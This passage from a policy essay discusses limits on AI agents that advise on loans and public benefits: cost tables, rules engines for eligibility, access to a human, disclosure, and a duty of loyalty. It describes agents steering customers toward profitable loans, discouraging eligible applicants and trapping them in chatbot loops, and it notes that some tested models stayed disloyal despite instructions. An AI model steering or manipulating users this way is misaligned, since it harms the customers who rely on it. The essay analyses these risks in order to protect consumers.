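| No commission data or sales tuning | Learning to favour profitable loans | Biases the model already has | Less feedback on what customers want | Tuning on "engagement", which happens to track sales |
| Costs for every option | Hiding a large total behind a small payment | Customers who ignore the total | More numbers to read | Showing totals only after an extra tap |
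| No bare prediction of refusal | Talking eligible people out of applying | A discouraging tone | Some people apply with no chance | A link to apply beneath a long warning |

The last limit has a bigger downside than it seems to, because a formal loan application usually appears on the person's credit record. The bank can reduce this downside by offering a preliminary check that other lenders can't see.

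It is less clear whether the table of costs would counteract a persuasive agent. Seeing the exact fees didn't protect most investors in the fund experiment, but they had to combine two fees themselves, while Dana would see a single total for each loan. That should help, but the bank would have to run a steering experiment with the table on the screen to find out how much.

### A rules engine for benefits

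Steering is easier to limit in a benefits agent than in a loan agent, because law and regulations largely settle who qualifies. An agency can put the eligibility rules into a rules engine, a program that takes facts such as age, income and household size and works out which benefits a person can probably get. New York City has used one for years on its ACCESS NYC website, which screens people for more than 30 programmes. The agent would collect the facts and explain the result, but leave the eligibility calculation to the engine.

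If Ruth asked about Medicaid, the engine would still check every programme it covers and return two results, Medicaid and about $119 a month from SNAP. It would also always give the same result for the same facts, unlike the city's MyCity chatbot, whose answers about housing vouchers varied.

The engine moves some of the risk to the questions and how the agent records the answers. If Ruth mentions that her son sometimes gives her money and the agent enters it as regular income, the engine will correctly apply the rules to the wrong facts. The agent should show Ruth the facts it has entered and let her correct them. The page should also display the engine's result in fixed wording beside the agent's explanation, so that a mistaken explanation can't replace it.

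A complete check needs a lot of facts, and long forms discourage people. The agency can avoid many questions by using information it already has, as Pennsylvania did with its Medicaid records. It can also answer the question about Medicaid first and then ask only what it needs for SNAP.

An error in the engine would affect everyone in the same situation, but this also makes it easier to find and correct than an error a chatbot makes only some of the time. The engine can't settle cases that depend on an official's judgement. An agency could also adopt one in name only, by loading just the benefits it wants to promote or by treating "probably not eligible" as a final decision. Every negative result should include a way to apply anyway, because a person can appeal only a formal refusal.

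### Access to a person

Some customers need a person, and a chatbot can make one hard to reach. The CFPB's 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* estimates that 98 million people in the United States used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and notes that the ten largest commercial banks all had one. It describes "doom loops", in which a chatbot keeps giving unhelpful replies and offers no way out. One customer trying to pay a credit card bill on its due date expected a late fee because the virtual assistant kept going in circles. Another disputed a debt, but the company's chat feature kept asking for a login to an account the customer didn't have.

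Chatbots can also miss a dispute if the customer doesn't use the words they recognise. The dispute then reaches nobody who can handle it, and the customer could lose legal rights, because a bank has to investigate certain disputes once a customer raises them. The report relies on complaints, so it can't show how common these problems are. It also created no new obligations for banks.

In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would make it a deceptive trade practice for a business to use a chatbot or phone menu without clearly telling people at the start that they are not dealing with a person, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. Businesses would also have to offer a simple way to reach a human representative (Davy (2026), in *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*) and connect people quickly when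 the chatbot can't help (Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*). Sundaram reports that the rule would cover any company doing business in the city, and that the city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November.

The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. The CFPB report cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per conversation, so a $3,500 fine would cancel the savings from 5,000 conversations. A large bank would have a strong reason to comply if the city counts each stranded customer as a separate violation, but could treat the fine as a minor expense if the city counts a faulty chatbot as one violation.

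The rule would help people who know they are stuck. Dana didn't know she was stuck, so she would have had no reason to ask for a person. An agent should therefore offer to transfer the user to a person, without being asked, whenever it can't confirm that the user qualifies, finds no suitable option or warns of a refusal. The rule concerns businesses, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agency's benefits chatbot.

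The Pennsylvania experiment showed that it also matters who answers. A bank could technically comply with the rule by connecting customers to someone who reads out the chatbot's answer, or who earns a bonus for selling the five-year plan. The person needs access to the conversation, authority to offer every option, and pay that doesn't depend on which one the customer chooses. This limit is the most expensive, since banks adopted chatbots largely to save on staff.

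### Disclosure

The bank label in the fund experiment and the "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment disclosed a conflict of interest but had no clear effect on what people chose. Operators would probably prefer to rely on disclosure alone because it is cheaper, but a customer who learns that a bank profits from her loan still doesn't know how much more the loan costs her or what else she could have had.

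Disclosure can even make choices worse. In 2004, economists at the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, showed loan offers to more than 500 recent mortgage borrowers. When the offers disclosed the broker's pay, a significant share of people chose a more expensive loan. The disclosure also put borrowers off brokers' loans that cost the same or less. They apparently focused on what the broker earned instead of what they would pay, so showing the total cost of each loan is more useful.

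### A duty of loyalty or fixed rules?

Fixed rules can't anticipate everything an agent might do in a conversation. The alternative is a duty of loyalty, which requires an adviser to act in the customer's interest and leaves regulators and courts to judge whether the adviser did.

American consumer finance law already has a similar rule. It bans "abusive" practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a customer who reasonably relies on a company to act in her interests. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) explains how this applies to comparison websites and apps, explicitly including chatbots. A company could break the law by ranking a loan higher, or putting it fewer clicks away, because the lender pays more. It could also break the law by asking for a customer's preferences and then presenting a product that pays the company more as the best match.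 The bureau was less concerned about companies that accept commissions but ignore them when ranking products. Regulators don't need to prove substantial injury to show that a practice is abusive, which would help in cases like Dana's, where customers don't know what they have lost.

The bureau withdrew this circular on 12 May 2025, along with its 2023 policy statement on abusive practices and dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It argued that guidance should exist only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, but said the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". The notice doesn't list a separate 2023 opinion on mortgage comparison websites, which rests on a different law.

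The ban on abusive practices still applies after the circular's withdrawal. State attorneys general can enforce it, and NCLC (2025) argues that lawyers can keep using the withdrawn documents in court. But a company that steers people through a chatbot now has less to fear from the federal regulator, which announced in the withdrawal notice that it was cutting back its enforcement.

Loyalty covers more than fixed rules do. It applies to an agent's tone, to a misleading comparison, and to the hardship loan with conditions that almost nobody meets. Its weakness is that people can disagree about what it requires, such as whether the hardship loan was in Dana's interest if she had no heating. A bank could defend almost any single recommendation by pointing to something the customer had mentioned. An operator also can't make an agent loyal just by instructing it to be, as two of the models in the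 flight tests showed.

Fixed rules, by contrast, let an auditor check thousands of conversations for the three loans, their order and their totals without deciding what was best for anyone. Because the rules are clear, an operator can also see exactly what they don't cover.

Regulation Z bans steering against the borrower's interest but protects originators who show the right options. That makes some sense for a human broker, whose pay no longer depends on the loan's interest rate. The same protection would be too generous for an AI agent, because the bank could show the required table of options and then have the agent talk people out of the first one. A safe harbour for agents should therefore cover only the choice and order of the options, and everything the agent says about them should remain subject to the duty of loyalty.
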